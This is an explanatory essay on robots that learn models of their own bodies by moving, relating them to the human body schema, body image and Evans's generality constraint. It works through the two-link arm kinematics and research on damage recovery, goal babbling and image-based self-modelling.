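# Robot body self-models, the body schema and the generality constraint

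## Body models in people and robots, and the question about concepts

Some robots learn about their own bodies by moving them. In the simplest case, a jointed arm fixed to a table sends random commands to its motors. After each movement, it records its joint angles from internal sensors and its hand position, which a camera can supply. Given enough of these pairs, a learning program finds a rule that links joint angles to hand positions, including many positions the arm has never reached. If someone then puts a block on the table, the arm can use the rule to pick joint angles that bring its hand to the block, even though no one programmed in the length of its forearm.

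At that point the arm has information about its own body and uses it to move. A person reaching for the same block has such information too, but can also think "my hand is close to the block", and can use the same idea of a hand to think that the hand is cold, or that somebody else's hand is closer. Whether a learned body model could support thoughts of that kind, or can only steer movement, depends partly on engineering and partly on what a concept is.

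### Learning a body by moving it

A *robot self-model* is a learned model that predicts the position, shape or movement of the robot's own body. "Self" here means only that the body belongs to the robot doing the predicting. Roboticists call the random or exploratory movement from which such a model learns *motor babbling*, by analogy with an infant's first sounds. In *Baby Sophia*, Zarifis, Chalkiadakis and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated infant that learned through babbling what its hands look like. Rewards for novelty then led it to make new hand movements and follow them with its gaze. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), uniformly random babbling can use too many trials on redundant movements, which is why some robots instead start from outcomes they are trying to reach.

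*Proprioception* is the sensing of one's own posture and movement from within. In people it comes from receptors in the joints, muscles and tendons, and it lets them touch their nose with their eyes shut. In a robot it consists mainly of joint readings.

The rule that the arm learned is a *forward model*, which predicts the result of a motor command or joint configuration. Given a shoulder angle and an elbow angle, the model returns a hand position. Reaching requires the reverse, finding the angles that put the hand in a wanted position. The arm can adjust the angles in the forward model until the predicted hand position matches the target, or it can learn a separate *inverse model* that computes the command directly from the goal. As de Vignemont, Pitron and Alsmith explain in *What is the body schema?* (2021), theories of human motor control also use both models. An inverse model computes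 the command while a forward model predicts what the action will be like, given the body that carries it out.

Existing robots can do much more than the arm on the table. In 2019, Robert Kwiatkowski and Hod Lipson at Columbia University trained a robot that started with no information about whether it was an arm, a snake or a spider. Columbia Engineering reported that after moving at random for a short time and computing for about a day, the robot had built a simulation of itself, which it could use to take on new tasks and detect damage. *Controlling diverse robots by inferring Jacobian fields with deep networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses video of a robot's random actions to learn the robot's three-dimensional shape and how each point on it moves under a given command. According to MIT EECS's *Robot, know thyself*, the method can control a soft hand that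 contains no sensors. The humanoid in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) learned to tell its own body from others, formed a three-dimensional model of it and used the model to reach for things. That model covers the body's geometry but not its physics, including its weight, so the robot needed external support while it copied a person's whole-body movements.

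### Body schema and body image

Neurologists and psychologists have an older vocabulary for people's body models. The *body schema* is a representation of the body that guides action, in a form the motor system can use directly. De Vignemont and colleagues give the example of switching on a light. To stretch far enough, a person needs information about the arm's starting position and also its length, which may not have changed in ten years.

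The word "directly" matters in that definition because arithmetic can also guide action, but only indirectly. Someone cutting a cake into six can use the fact that 360 divided by 6 is 60, but the result first has to be translated into motor terms. De Vignemont and colleagues attribute the difference to *format*, the code in which a mind or machine represents information. The length of an arm could be represented as a quantity for the motor system, as something like a picture, or as the sentence "my arms are rather long".

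The *body image* is the family of body representations used for perception, belief and feeling rather than for guiding action. A person draws on it when they see a photograph of themselves, think "I'm shorter than I imagined" and feel annoyed. Only part of the body image is conceptual. *Immersive Virtual Reality and Virtual Embodiment for Pain Relief*, a medical review, lists three elements that studies of the body image distinguish: how people perceive, understand and feel about their bodies. Researchers often also include the *body structural description*, a visual and spatial map of how the parts of the body fit together.

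Both names are about a century old. The French physician Pierre Bonnier wrote of a *schéma* of the body in 1905, but the better-known source is a 1911 paper by the British neurologists Henry Head and Gordon Holmes, as Vallar recounts in *Body schema and body image as internal representations of the body* (2024). Head and Holmes examined patients whose brain lesions had disturbed their sense of touch and position. Such a patient might show exactly where on the skin the examiner had touched, yet not know where the limb was. Head and Holmes inferred that the brain keeps a constantly updated model of posture, which they called a "schema", and compares each new position with it. They proposed a separate schema of the body's surface for locating touches. They thought these schemas could include things a person wears, such as the feather in a woman's hat.

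The Austrian psychiatrist Paul Schilder established the term "body image" with *The Image and Appearance of the Human Body* (1935), but he used it as a synonym for "body schema", and many later neurologists did the same. Head and Holmes's 1911 paper can itself be read in two ways. The entry on bodily awareness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits Head and Holmes with a third model, a conscious body image, while Vallar finds only the two schemata, with "image" as their word for past impressions that rise into consciousness. Cognitive scientists began to distinguish schema from image only in the 1980s, and they have not agreed on how to do it.

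Roboticists have adopted both the terms and their loose usage. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) calls its robot's learned visual model a "body schema". Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022) uses the human "body image" to introduce another learned model of a robot's whole body. The label a laboratory picks is therefore poor evidence of which human representation, if either, its model resembles.

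### Concepts and the generality constraint

A belief, a perception or a model has *content*, meaning that it represents things as being a certain way. Content is *conceptual* if having it requires having the concepts that specify it, and *nonconceptual* if it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) gives the example of believing that one's car is in the driveway. Particle physics could describe what makes this belief true, but that description would misstate the belief, because the believer is thinking about a car and a driveway and may not know what a quark is. To say what someone believes, one must use only concepts that the person has.

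Perception seems less tightly bound to concepts. Someone with a bent elbow can feel how far it is bent, and can feel it open slightly, without having a concept for either angle. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke has argued along these lines that a person's experience is finer-grained than their concepts. Other philosophers ascribe nonconceptual content to infants and animals, or to unconscious early stages of visual processing. A robot's forward model can be compared to those stages, since an engineer describes what it represents in terms of angles and distances, but the robot needs no concept of an angle to use it.

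The philosopher Gareth Evans brought the notion of nonconceptual content into analytic philosophy in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). The same book contains a condition on conceptual thought called the *generality constraint*. Under this constraint, anyone who can think "a is F" and "b is G" must also be able to think "a is G" and "b is F". For example, someone who can think "Anji is tall" and "Bryce is tired" must also be able to think "Anji is tired" and "Bryce is tall", even if these new thoughts are false and the person never has cause to think them. On Evans's view, thinking about Anji is one ability and thinking of someone as tired is another, and a person who has both can combine them.

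A simple device illustrates how a system can fail the generality constraint. Suppose a panel in an office lobby has one lamp that lights when Anji arrives and another that lights when a parcel comes for Bryce. The panel carries information about two people and two kinds of event, but it cannot register a parcel for Anji unless someone adds a lamp, because no part of it stands for Anji in general or for parcels in general.

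Philosophers disagree about how far the recombining must reach. *The generality of particular thought* rejects a strong version of the constraint in favour of a weaker one. Philosophers often also look for *stimulus independence*, the ability to use a representation when nothing in the present situation prompts it. For example, someone on a train might wonder whether Anji, in another city, is tired.

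The robot arm's forward model is hard to judge against the generality constraint. It accepts combinations of shoulder and elbow angle that never occurred during motor babbling and usually gets the hand position about right, so it can recombine something. But the two angles are inputs to one calculation, and it is far from obvious that combining them resembles combining the idea of a particular person with the idea of being tired.

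### Awareness of the body from within

People have a kind of access to their own bodies that they have to no other object. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bodily Awareness* gives the example of someone reading an article who feels, without looking, that their legs are crossed and that one hand is moving towards a coffee mug. *Somatic self-awareness* is awareness of one's own body from within, through proprioception, touch and related senses.

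On one view, this awareness serves the control of movement without supplying concepts. Evans held that information from the perceptual systems, including somatic proprioception, is nonconceptual, and that concepts enter when a thinking and reasoning system uses that information. Kristina Musholt developed a related position in *Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness?* (2015). To pick up the mug, a person needs to register where it is relative to their hand and body. This information always concerns the person who has it, so the experience doesn't need to mark it as being about that person, and doing so would take extra work without improving control. Musholt treats the content of such experience as a kind of know-how. The self is represented explicitly only when a thinker who already has a concept of self applies it and judges "I am reaching for the mug".

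José Luis Bermúdez disagrees, and argued in 1998 that perception and proprioception do represent the self, though nonconceptually. Neither philosopher thinks that feeling one's limbs requires a concept of oneself, so their disagreement does not affect the point about concepts. *Self-concernment without self-reference* raises a sharper challenge by defending the older view that self-consciousness requires self-concepts. It argues that if the evidence did show that infants or animals knowingly refer to themselves, then by Evans's own constraint they would already have primitive self-concepts, and there would be no nonconceptual middle stage.

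Musholt was describing living creatures, but the description fits the arm rather well. The arm's joint readings can come only from its own joints, so its forward model needs no component that stands for "me". If an engineer copies the trained model onto a second arm of the same build, it will work just as well there, and it will be a model of the second arm because it is wired to that arm.

### Modelling a body, thinking about oneself and being conscious

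Reports about such robots tend not to distinguish between three claims: that the robot has a model of its body, that it thinks about itself, and that it is conscious. Yuhang Hu, who led a Columbia study in which robots watched their own movements on video, spoke of "kinematic self-awareness" in The Engineer's *Robots learn resilience by observing their motions*, and MIT EECS presented its camera-trained system as a step towards "self-aware robots". A reader could take these phrases to mean any of the three, but the experiments bear on the first.

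Researchers can test whether a robot models its body by checking how closely the predicted hand position matches the real one, and whether reaching gets worse when they disable the model. By that standard, many robots model their bodies, and so do some quite simple animals. Crayfish plan their movements when they chase prey, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts as possible evidence of an internal body model much like a primate's body schema. Few people would infer from this that crayfish have beliefs about themselves.

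A *first-person thought* is a thought about oneself as oneself, of the kind a speaker expresses with "I". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on self-consciousness uses Oedipus to distinguish such thoughts from those that merely happen to be about oneself. Oedipus learned that the killer of Laius would meet a terrible fate. He was that killer, so the thought was about him, but he did not know it and went on as before. Only the thought "I will meet a terrible fate" changed what he did. A robot could be in the same position if it tracked an arm through a camera and predicted the arm's path correctly, but had nothing to connect that arm with the one it was moving.

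The humanoid that tells its own body from others has connected the two, which is an advance, but this may not amount to having a thought with "I" in it. Psychologists face the same uncertainty with apes. Chimpanzees that wake from an anaesthetic with a red mark on their face will touch the mark once they see it in a mirror. They can evidently match the reflection to their own body, but whether they are also aware of themselves as subjects remains open.

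Whether the robot is conscious, in the sense that there is anything it feels like to be the robot, is a separate question. Even in people, having a body model is not enough for consciousness. *An Overview of the Body Schema and Body Image* quotes the philosopher Shaun Gallagher's definition, on which the body schema works "without awareness", and people do not notice most of what keeps them upright as they walk. Evans's generality constraint does not test for consciousness either, since it concerns which thoughts a thinker can put together. The other two questions can therefore be studied without settling this one. Comparison with the human body schema and body image helps to say what kind of body model a robot has, and the generality constraint gives a way to ask whether such a model could contribute to thought about oneself.

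Philosophers developed their arguments about the generality constraint and self-awareness for human adults, infants and animals, so applying them to a robot's self-model extends them to a new case. Roboticists have also found a gap between body models and concepts. The survey *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots* (2020) discusses the idea that the body shapes the concepts people think with, but leaves open how a computational model could ground concepts in sensing and movement.

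## Learning joint geometry from random movement

The arm on the table learns in a loop. A program first fits a model to recorded pairs of joint readings and hand positions. It then uses the model to predict where the hand will go under a command the arm has not tried, sends that command, and compares the prediction with what the camera shows. If the two differ by more than the usual measurement noise, the program adds the new pair to its data and fits the model again.

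Roboticists have made different choices about what kind of model the program fits and which commands it sends. These choices affect how many movements a robot needs, how well it handles changes to its body, and whether anyone can read the body's geometry off the finished model. An arm with two links illustrates why.

### From joint angles to hand position

*Forward kinematics* is the calculation that takes a robot's joint angles to the position of its hand. It deals only in geometry and ignores weight and force. Suppose the arm moves flat over the table, with an upper arm of length L₁ = 0.30 m and a forearm of length L₂ = 0.25 m. The shoulder sits at the origin, x runs to the right and y runs straight ahead. The shoulder angle θ₁ is the angle between the x-axis and the upper arm, and the elbow angle θ₂ is how far the forearm turns away from the line of the upper arm. The forearm then points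 in the direction θ₁ + θ₂, and the hand is at

x = L₁ cos θ₁ + L₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = L₁ sin θ₁ + L₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

With the shoulder at 30 degrees and the elbow at 45, the forearm points at 75 degrees. That gives x = 0.2598 + 0.0647 = 0.3245 and y = 0.1500 + 0.2415 = 0.3915, so the hand is at about (0.32, 0.39) m.

### Turning a wanted movement into a command

One way to find the joint angles for a wanted hand position is to go in small steps. The *Jacobian* is a table of numbers that gives, for the current posture, how far and in which direction the hand moves when each joint turns slightly. For the posture above it amounts to two equations, with angles in radians and distances in metres:

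Δx ≈ −0.391 Δθ₁ − 0.241 Δθ₂

Δy ≈ 0.325 Δθ₁ + 0.065 Δθ₂

Rotating the shoulder one more degree therefore moves the hand about 7 mm left and 6 mm forward, while rotating the elbow one more degree moves it about 4 mm left and 1 mm forward.

Inverting the Jacobian gives the changes in joint angle needed for a desired hand movement. To move the hand 1 cm to the right without moving it forward or back, the shoulder has to turn by about +0.7 degrees and the elbow by about −3.5 degrees. The Jacobian changes as the arm moves, so these angles are slightly off, and the hand ends up about 0.3 mm from its target. A controller then recomputes the Jacobian in the new posture and takes another step.

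The method runs into trouble when the arm is straight. Either joint can then only swing the hand sideways, and no combination of small turns pushes it outwards or pulls it in. Close to that posture a solution exists but may call for enormous joint movements. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, use an established remedy called damped least squares:

Δq = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λ²I)⁻¹e

Here J is the Jacobian, e is the distance and direction the hand still has to travel, and Δq is the list of joint changes. The small number λ penalises large joint changes, which keeps the command reasonable but adds a little error to the hand's path.

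### Recovering the link lengths and noticing damage

Now suppose the program can read the joint angles but does not have the link lengths. For any posture that it has tried, it can work out the sines and cosines, which leaves two equations with two unknowns. The posture above gives

0.3245 = 0.866 L₁ + 0.259 L₂

0.3915 = 0.500 L₁ + 0.966 L₂

and the only solution is L₁ = 0.30 and L₂ = 0.25. With perfect measurements a single posture would do. Real cameras make errors, so the program collects many postures and picks the lengths that make the total squared distance between predicted and observed hand positions as small as possible.

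Some postures are more useful than others. When the arm is straight, the hand is 0.55 m from the shoulder, which gives the sum of the two lengths but not the individual lengths. More straight-arm readings would not separate them. Random babbling is useful partly because it rarely keeps the arm straight.

Suppose someone then fits a forearm only 0.20 m long. With the joints at 30 and 45 degrees again, the model still predicts (0.3245, 0.3915), but the camera measures the hand at (0.3116, 0.3432). The prediction is off by 1.3 cm along one axis and 4.8 cm along the other, or 5 cm in a straight line. The error will be 5 cm in every other posture too, always along the line of the forearm. If the upper arm were 5 cm shorter instead, the error would lie along the upper arm. A shoulder sensor that had slipped by about 5.6 degrees could also produce a 5 cm error in this posture, but it would be at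 right angles to the line from shoulder to hand and would shrink as the arm folded up. A handful of new postures is therefore enough to show that something has changed and to identify it. Refitting the model gives L₂ = 0.20 and leaves L₁ unchanged.

This works smoothly because the programmer supplied the form of the equations, so the program did not have to infer that the arm has two links or that a hinge joins them.

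### Choosing movements that separate rival models

Engineers usually supply far more than that. According to *Body Schema in Robotics* (Hoffmann, Marques and colleagues, 2010), one estimate puts programming at about a third of the cost of an industrial robot system, and developing the model of the robot is a substantial part of that work. Engineers may have to redo the model when parts wear out or break.

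In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson at Cornell University described a walking robot that could do some of this for itself. It had four legs, eight motorised joints with an angle sensor on each, and two sensors for the tilt of its body. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that the engineers had provided a physics simulator containing the robot's rigid parts, its motors and the ground. The robot had no information about how the parts fitted together.

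The robot first made an arbitrary movement and recorded how its body tilted. An optimisation program then built 15 candidate models that roughly fit the reading, and searched for a movement for which the models' predicted tilt readings differed most. The robot made that movement, the program revised the models, and the cycle repeated. After 16 movements, the program kept the most accurate model.

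The two-link arm shows why it helps to test movements on which the candidates disagree. Suppose one candidate has link lengths of 0.30 and 0.25 m and another has the lengths swapped. Both predict the same hand position when the arm is straight, so straightening it would not help to choose between them. With the shoulder at zero and the elbow at 90 degrees, one candidate predicts that the hand will be at (0.30, 0.25) and the other at (0.25, 0.30). These positions are about 7 cm apart, so a single observation is enough to tell the candidates apart.

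Bongard, Zykov and Lipson ran their method 30 times and compared it with two versions that used random movements. Each version was allowed 16 movements and about the same amount of computing. The robot that chose its movements was more likely to find the right arrangement of its parts, and its models were more accurate on average. One random version updated its models after every movement, while the other made all its movements before building any models. Updating after every movement brought no improvement, so the gain seems to have come from the choice of movements.

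A robot in this position has no outside standard for checking its model. Bongard and his colleagues found that disagreement among the candidate models could partly substitute for one, because runs that ended with more disagreement also tended to end with larger errors. The correlation was only 0.425, though, and candidates can agree while sharing a mistake.

The program used the best model to work out a gait in simulation, and the physical robot moved forward with it, though not exactly as far as predicted. The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The sensor readings stopped matching the predictions, so the program restarted its cycle of modelling and movement and eventually produced a model with a shorter leg and a different gait. At this stage the program kept the arrangement of parts it had already inferred and changed only their sizes, so the recovery resembles the case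 of the shortened forearm more than learning a body from scratch.

Bongard told Scientific American that earlier robots might have needed hundreds of thousands of trials to recover from an injury, and that a planetary rover attempting that many could "damage itself further or fall off a cliff".

Other robots of the period started with different amounts of information. Hoffmann and colleagues describe a humanoid, used by Hersch and colleagues, that was given the number, type and order of its joints and learned their positions and orientations by watching its own body. When the researchers gave the robot a stick, it extended its model to include the stick within two or three minutes. Sturm and colleagues went further, using arms of up to seven joints without giving their program the order of the parts. The program modelled how each pair of parts moved relative to each other, discarded the pairs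 whose motion it could not model well, and linked the rest into the simplest adequate chain.

### One self-model for several tasks

In 2019, Lipson and his doctoral student Robert Kwiatkowski described a Columbia robot arm with four joints. Its self-model was a neural network, and it did not use the ready-made simulator. *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019) reports that the arm recorded about a thousand trajectories of a hundred points each. Early versions of the model had large errors in how the joints fitted together. After less than 35 hours of training, the model matched the physical arm to within about 4 cm.

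Kwiatkowski and Lipson then had the arm pick up objects from set places on the ground and drop them in a container. It succeeded every time when it could correct its estimate of its own position between steps, and 44 percent of the time when it had to carry out the whole movement from the model without feedback. Kwiatkowski compared the second test to picking up a glass of water with one's eyes closed. The difference is about what one would expect from a model with errors of several centimetres. The perfect score is poor evidence of an accurate model, because feedback can compensate for much of the model's error.

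The researchers called the model "task-agnostic" because it had learned how the arm moves, not how to pick things up. According to Discover's *Scientists Gave This Robot Arm a Self Image and Watched It Learn*, the arm could use the same model to write "hi" with a marker, without further training. A robot that learns one task by trial and error has no model to reuse and may have to start again for the next task.

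In *Zero Shot Learning on Simulated Robots* (2019), a robot moves at random, learns to predict its own next state, and then practises a new task entirely inside the learned model. The new task requires computing time but no additional movement. This cut the data the robot needed by a factor of between 100 and 1,000, with the largest reductions for the most complex robots, although the paper tested this only in simulation.

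To imitate damage, Kwiatkowski and Lipson replaced one piece of the arm with a longer 3D-printed part that held the gripper at a different angle. The arm detected the change, recorded more random movements and retrained its model. It then resumed moving objects almost as well as before.

### Babbling towards a goal

Purely random movement is practical for an arm with four joints. If each joint has ten settings, there are 10,000 combinations, and a learner needs to try only a sample of them. With fifty joints there are 10⁵⁰ combinations, so random movement could cover only a tiny fraction of them.

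A robot that tries to learn an inverse model directly, going from hand positions to joint angles without a forward model, faces another problem. The two-link arm can put its hand at (0.32, 0.39) with the shoulder at 30 degrees and the elbow at 45, or with the shoulder at about 71 degrees and the elbow at −45, bending the other way. Babbling will produce both postures, and a standard learning program given two sets of joint angles for the same hand position tends to average them. Although both examples are correct, their average is a straight arm pointing at about 50 degrees, which overshoots the target by 4 cm.

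Rolf, Steil and Gienger (2010), in *Goal Babbling Permits Direct Learning of Inverse Kinematics*, dealt with both difficulties by having the robot try to reach goals before it had learned how. Their program starts with a crude inverse model that keeps the hand near a resting posture whatever the goal. It picks several goals, uses the model to attempt straight movements between them, adds small random disturbances, and records where the hand actually goes. It weights each recorded posture by the direction of the hand's movement, from full weight if the hand moved in the intended direction to zero if it moved in the opposite one. Postures also get more weight if a small turn of the joints moved the hand a long way. The program then refits the inverse model to the weighted data and repeats the process.

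Because the attempts follow continuous paths, when the arm switches from one way of bending to the other, usually either the hand drifts off course or the joints turn while the hand stays still. The weights filter out most of these postures before the program can average them. Without the disturbances, the program could keep producing the same few hand positions indefinitely.

In simulation, Rolf and colleagues trained planar arms with up to fifty joints and a total length of 1 m. When the task was only to control the height of the hand, the fifty-joint arm was accurate to about 2 cm after 10,000 rounds. They also trained a simulated Honda humanoid to reach points in a 20 cm cube in front of its body, using nine degrees of freedom in its arm and hips. Even the simplest version of the inverse model was accurate to around 1.5 cm. Rolf and Steil report in *Goal Babbling* that learning with fifty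 joints requires only slightly more movements than learning with two, and that the method worked on a physical robot arm modelled on an elephant's trunk.

Goal babbling may also describe infants' early movement better than random babbling does. Rolf and Steil cite studies in which newborns who could see an object moved their arms towards it more often than away from it, months before they could grasp anything. On this view, infants learn to reach by trying to reach, so a robot's random movement is less like a baby's early movement than the word "babbling" suggests.

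Goal babbling is efficient because it looks for one good posture for each goal and ignores the others. This is a disadvantage if an obstacle later blocks the learned posture. The method can also get stuck if the resting posture is too close to a joint's limit. In *Local Online Motor Babbling*, Liu, Hitzmann and colleagues (2019) argue that the ignored solutions can be valuable in themselves, especially in a robot with artificial muscles, where different patterns of muscle activation can achieve the same goal with different stiffness. Their robot arm, which had ten degrees of freedom, first used goal babbling to find out where it could reach, then babbled locally around a chosen goal to explore the alternatives.

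Such a robot may also end up with only a partial model of its body. An inverse model of this kind gives a posture for each place within reach, but it can't be used to predict where the hand would be in a posture the robot never uses, as a forward model can. Goal-directed movement can also be used to learn a forward model, however. Rolf and Steil mention a system by Baranes that learns part of a forward model this way and then inverts it mathematically.

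### Geometry in network weights and geometry in joint axes

Roboticists call a body model *explicit* if its components correspond one to one with the parts of the robot, and *implicit* if they do not. The equations for the two-link arm are explicit because L₂ represents only the length of the forearm. Kwiatkowski and Lipson's network is implicit because its predictions depend on the forearm's length, but no single weight stores it. An engineer could still recover the length by fixing the shoulder angle, moving the elbow through its range and measuring the radius of the arc formed by the predicted hand positions. If the forearm's length changes, an engineer can update the explicit model by changing L₂, but has to retrain the network, which may alter many weights.

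Hoffmann and colleagues write that an implicit model can interpolate between movements like those it has seen, whereas an explicit one can also extrapolate to new ones. Explicit models are easier to check too, which was one reason Bongard and colleagues used them. Anyone could look at the simulated robot and see whether its legs were in the right places. But an explicit model requires someone to write down the form of the geometry, and a soft hand that bends everywhere has no link lengths to write down. For robots like that, a network can learn the Jacobian, as in the camera-trained system from MIT. That system trains with several cameras but controls the robot with just one, at about 12 updates a second according to MIT EECS.

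Chen and Tan wanted a learned model that was explicit and could also produce a picture of the robot in any posture. They describe each joint by a *screw axis*, which for a hinge is the line in space that the joint turns about and for a sliding joint is the direction in which it slides. Posing the robot means starting from a reference posture and applying the joint movements one at a time. For the two-link arm, the reference posture could be the straight arm, with the shoulder axis at (0, 0), the elbow axis at (0.30, 0) and the hand at (0.55, 0). Turning the hand by 45 degrees about the elbow axis takes it to (0.477, 0.177). Turning that point by 30 degrees about the shoulder axis takes it to (0.32, 0.39), as before. The general formula is a product with one factor for each joint between the base and the hand:

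T(q) = exp(ξ̂₁q₁) exp(ξ̂₂q₂) … exp(ξ̂ₙqₙ)

Each ξ̂ encodes a joint's axis, and each q is the angle or distance the joint has moved. The Jacobian can be computed from the same axes. A hinge moves the hand at right angles to the line between its axis and the hand, and the hand moves faster the further it is from the axis. This is why the shoulder's two numbers in the earlier equations, −0.391 and 0.325, are the hand's coordinates swapped, with one sign changed.

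Chen and Tan gave the model images from calibrated cameras, outlines separating the robot from its background, joint readings and the order in which the joints connect, but not the manufacturer's drawings or the joint axes. They also supplied measured *end-effector poses* (the position and orientation of the hand) for a few postures. On the physical arm, an external camera measured these by tracking a marker attached to the hand. The images determine what the robot looks like and which visible surface belongs to which link, and the measured poses determine where the joint axes are. To find an axis, the robot moves one joint and keeps the others still, so the hand travels in a circle centred on that axis. The program then calculates the axis from between 6 and 25 measured poses.

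In a separate simulated test, Chen and Tan fitted all seven axes of an arm at once. The axes and the positions of the camera frame and the marker give 34 unknowns. Each pose supplies at most six numbers, so at least six poses are needed. With perfect measurements, four poses gave unstable answers, and eight brought the error on new postures below a millimetre. With 16 poses and simulated noise of 1 mm and a quarter of a degree, the error was 2.7 mm.

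An explicit model should keep working outside the range of its data, because rotation about a line follows the same formula at 210 degrees as at 20. Chen and Tan tested this on a simulated Panda, a seven-joint arm, by moving each joint between 4 and 61 degrees past the range of the fitting data. The model still rendered the arm intact, with some joint angles as large as 210 degrees. This test evaluated the rendered images and was done only in simulation. On the physical arm, the test images stayed within the training range of joint angles.

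The physical arm was a JAKA with six joints. At 15 test postures, the learned model predicted the hand's position with a median error of 6.4 mm. Chen and Tan used the same measurements to calibrate a baseline with the manufacturer's geometry, and its median error was 11.7 mm. The learned model was closer in 13 of the 15 postures. The results for reaching were more mixed. The learned model yielded usable joint angles for 14 of 15 targets and the manufacturer's geometry for 12, but on the 12 targets that both solved, the manufacturer's geometry brought the hand closer, with a median error of 4.8 mm against 6.0 mm. That comparison is harder to interpret because the two models used different implementations of the inverse calculation. When the external camera reported the remaining error during the reach, the learned model's median error fell from 6.2 to 4.3 mm. These results come from one arm,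 with each joint kept within 20 degrees of zero, and they are better evidence that the learned geometry predicts well than that it reaches better.

Chen and Tan also found that a model can look right and have the wrong geometry. They compared two versions of the Panda model that differed only in their joint axes, which came from images in one version and from measured poses in the other. The two were only 0.55 decibels apart on a standard measure of image similarity. But the average error in predicting the hand's position was 34.19 mm with axes from images and 2.49 mm with axes from measured poses. When the background was black instead of white, the version with the worse geometry scored slightly better on image similarity.

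The controller's own calculations did not reveal the error either. For 200 targets, both versions found joint angles that put the predicted hand within about 0.03 mm of the target on average. When the simulated arm carried out the commands, it missed by an average of 2.3 mm with the axes from measured poses and 7.6 mm with the axes from images. The two-link arm with the replaced forearm has the same problem. Its old model gives angles that put the predicted hand exactly on the block, but the real hand stops 5 cm away. Only measuring the real hand's position can reveal the mistake, and a robot that learns its body from silhouettes may not have that measurement.

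## Learning body shape from images and telling it from other bodies

The equations for the two-link arm treat the forearm as a line with no thickness. If someone puts a mug next to the arm's elbow, a controller using those equations may knock it over while moving the hand to the block. To avoid this, the robot needs a model of its whole shape in every posture it might take.

Cameras can supply the data for a robot's model of its own body, but an image, unlike a joint reading, may also include the table, an engineer or a second robot. Learning from images therefore requires identifying which part of each image shows the robot's body.

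### Asking whether the body fills a point

In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) trained an *occupancy model*, a function that takes a set of joint angles and a point in space and returns whether the body occupies that point. This avoids storing a separate three-dimensional shape for each posture, which would take a great deal of memory.

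Suppose each link of the two-link arm is 4 cm wide, and ask whether the arm occupies the point (0.30, 0.30) m. With the shoulder at 30 degrees and the elbow at 45, the answer is yes, because the middle of the forearm passes through that point. If the elbow straightens, the point is 9 cm clear of the arm and the answer is no. Asking this about enough points traces out the whole arm, and changing the angles gives its shape in a posture it has not yet taken.

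Chen and colleagues' network returns a *signed distance*, the distance from the point to the nearest part of the body's surface, with a minus sign if the point is inside. In the example it would return −2 cm for the first posture and 9 cm for the second. Training needs no labelled distances. Five depth cameras recorded points on the surface of a small commercial arm, and training pushed the network's output towards zero at those points. Training also pushed the output to increase by 1 cm for every 1 cm moved directly away from a surface, as true distances do. The physical arm moved through 7,888 postures at about 8 seconds each, which took roughly 17 and a half hours. The finished model took up 1.1 megabytes and was accurate to about 1 percent of the workspace.

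One part of the network processed the point, another processed the joint angles, and a few final layers combined the two. To find out what the joint-angle part had learned, Chen and colleagues attached two new layers to it and trained only those layers to predict the position of the hand. The error was about 0.5 cm, compared with 1.3 cm for a network of the same design trained from scratch to predict hand positions. The network had evidently learned something about how the joints move the hand when it learned the shape of the whole arm.

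A program can also plan with the model, because it can calculate how a small change in each joint angle would affect the network's output. To make the arm touch a ball, the program queries points on the ball's surface and adjusts the angles until the predicted body meets them. To avoid an obstacle, it queries points on the obstacle and rejects any posture in which the predicted body reaches them. In 100 simulated tasks with a 20 cm block in the way, the planner found 95 paths it predicted would be collision-free, and 92 of them were.

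The same model helped to diagnose damage. When its predictions stopped matching the camera data, a program searched for the joint angles that would best explain the body's recorded shape. In one test, the researchers had unplugged a motor, and the search kept returning about 90 degrees for that joint whatever the command, which identified the broken motor. In another, they had attached a plastic stick to the hand. The inferred angles matched the commands, so the program classified the damage as a change in the body's shape. Updating the model took about 50 new observations and eight minutes of training. The program chose only between two kinds of damage that the researchers had listed in advance, and they did not test both at once.

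### Training on outlines from one camera

In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson replaced the five depth cameras with one ordinary camera. Their training data paired joint readings with silhouettes, images in which the robot is white and everything else is black.

A silhouette contains no depth, so it cannot directly tell the network which points in space the body fills. The program gets round this by *rendering*, which means computing the picture that the model predicts. Each pixel corresponds to a straight line, or ray, running out from the camera. The program takes 64 points along the ray, and for each one the network returns a density d, which is high if the robot fills the point, and a visibility v, which is high if the camera has a clear view of it. The predicted brightness of the pixel is

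pixel = d₁v₁ + d₂v₂ + … + d₆₄v₆₄

A point on the far side of the arm should have high density but low visibility, so it adds little to the predicted pixel. If a predicted pixel is black where the real silhouette is white, training raises the values somewhere along that pixel's ray, and it lowers them in the opposite case.

One silhouette doesn't show how far along the ray the robot is. A thin rod pointing straight at the camera, for example, looks like a dot. Silhouettes from several directions narrow the possibilities, because every part of the body has to fall inside the outline in all of them. Hu and colleagues' camera never moved, but the arm's first two joints swivelled and tilted the whole arm in front of it, which has the same effect as moving a camera around a still arm. Their program uses this equivalence by undoing the rotation before it queries the network. For the two-link arm,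 asking whether the body fills (0.30, 0.30) with the shoulder at 30 degrees is the same as asking whether it fills (0.41, 0.11) with the shoulder at zero.

The coordinate network then receives the rotated point, the kinematic network receives the other two joint angles, and the prediction network combines their outputs into a density and a visibility. The researchers had written the rotations of the first two joints into the program, so it did not have to learn how those joints move the arm. The paper's abstract describes the method as eliminating the need for kinematic priors, but that is true for only two of the arm's four joints.

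Training sometimes failed at the start because most of each image is black, and a network could settle on predicting only black. The researchers restarted such runs, and for the first 200 rounds they trained only on the middle of the image, where the robot takes up more of the space.

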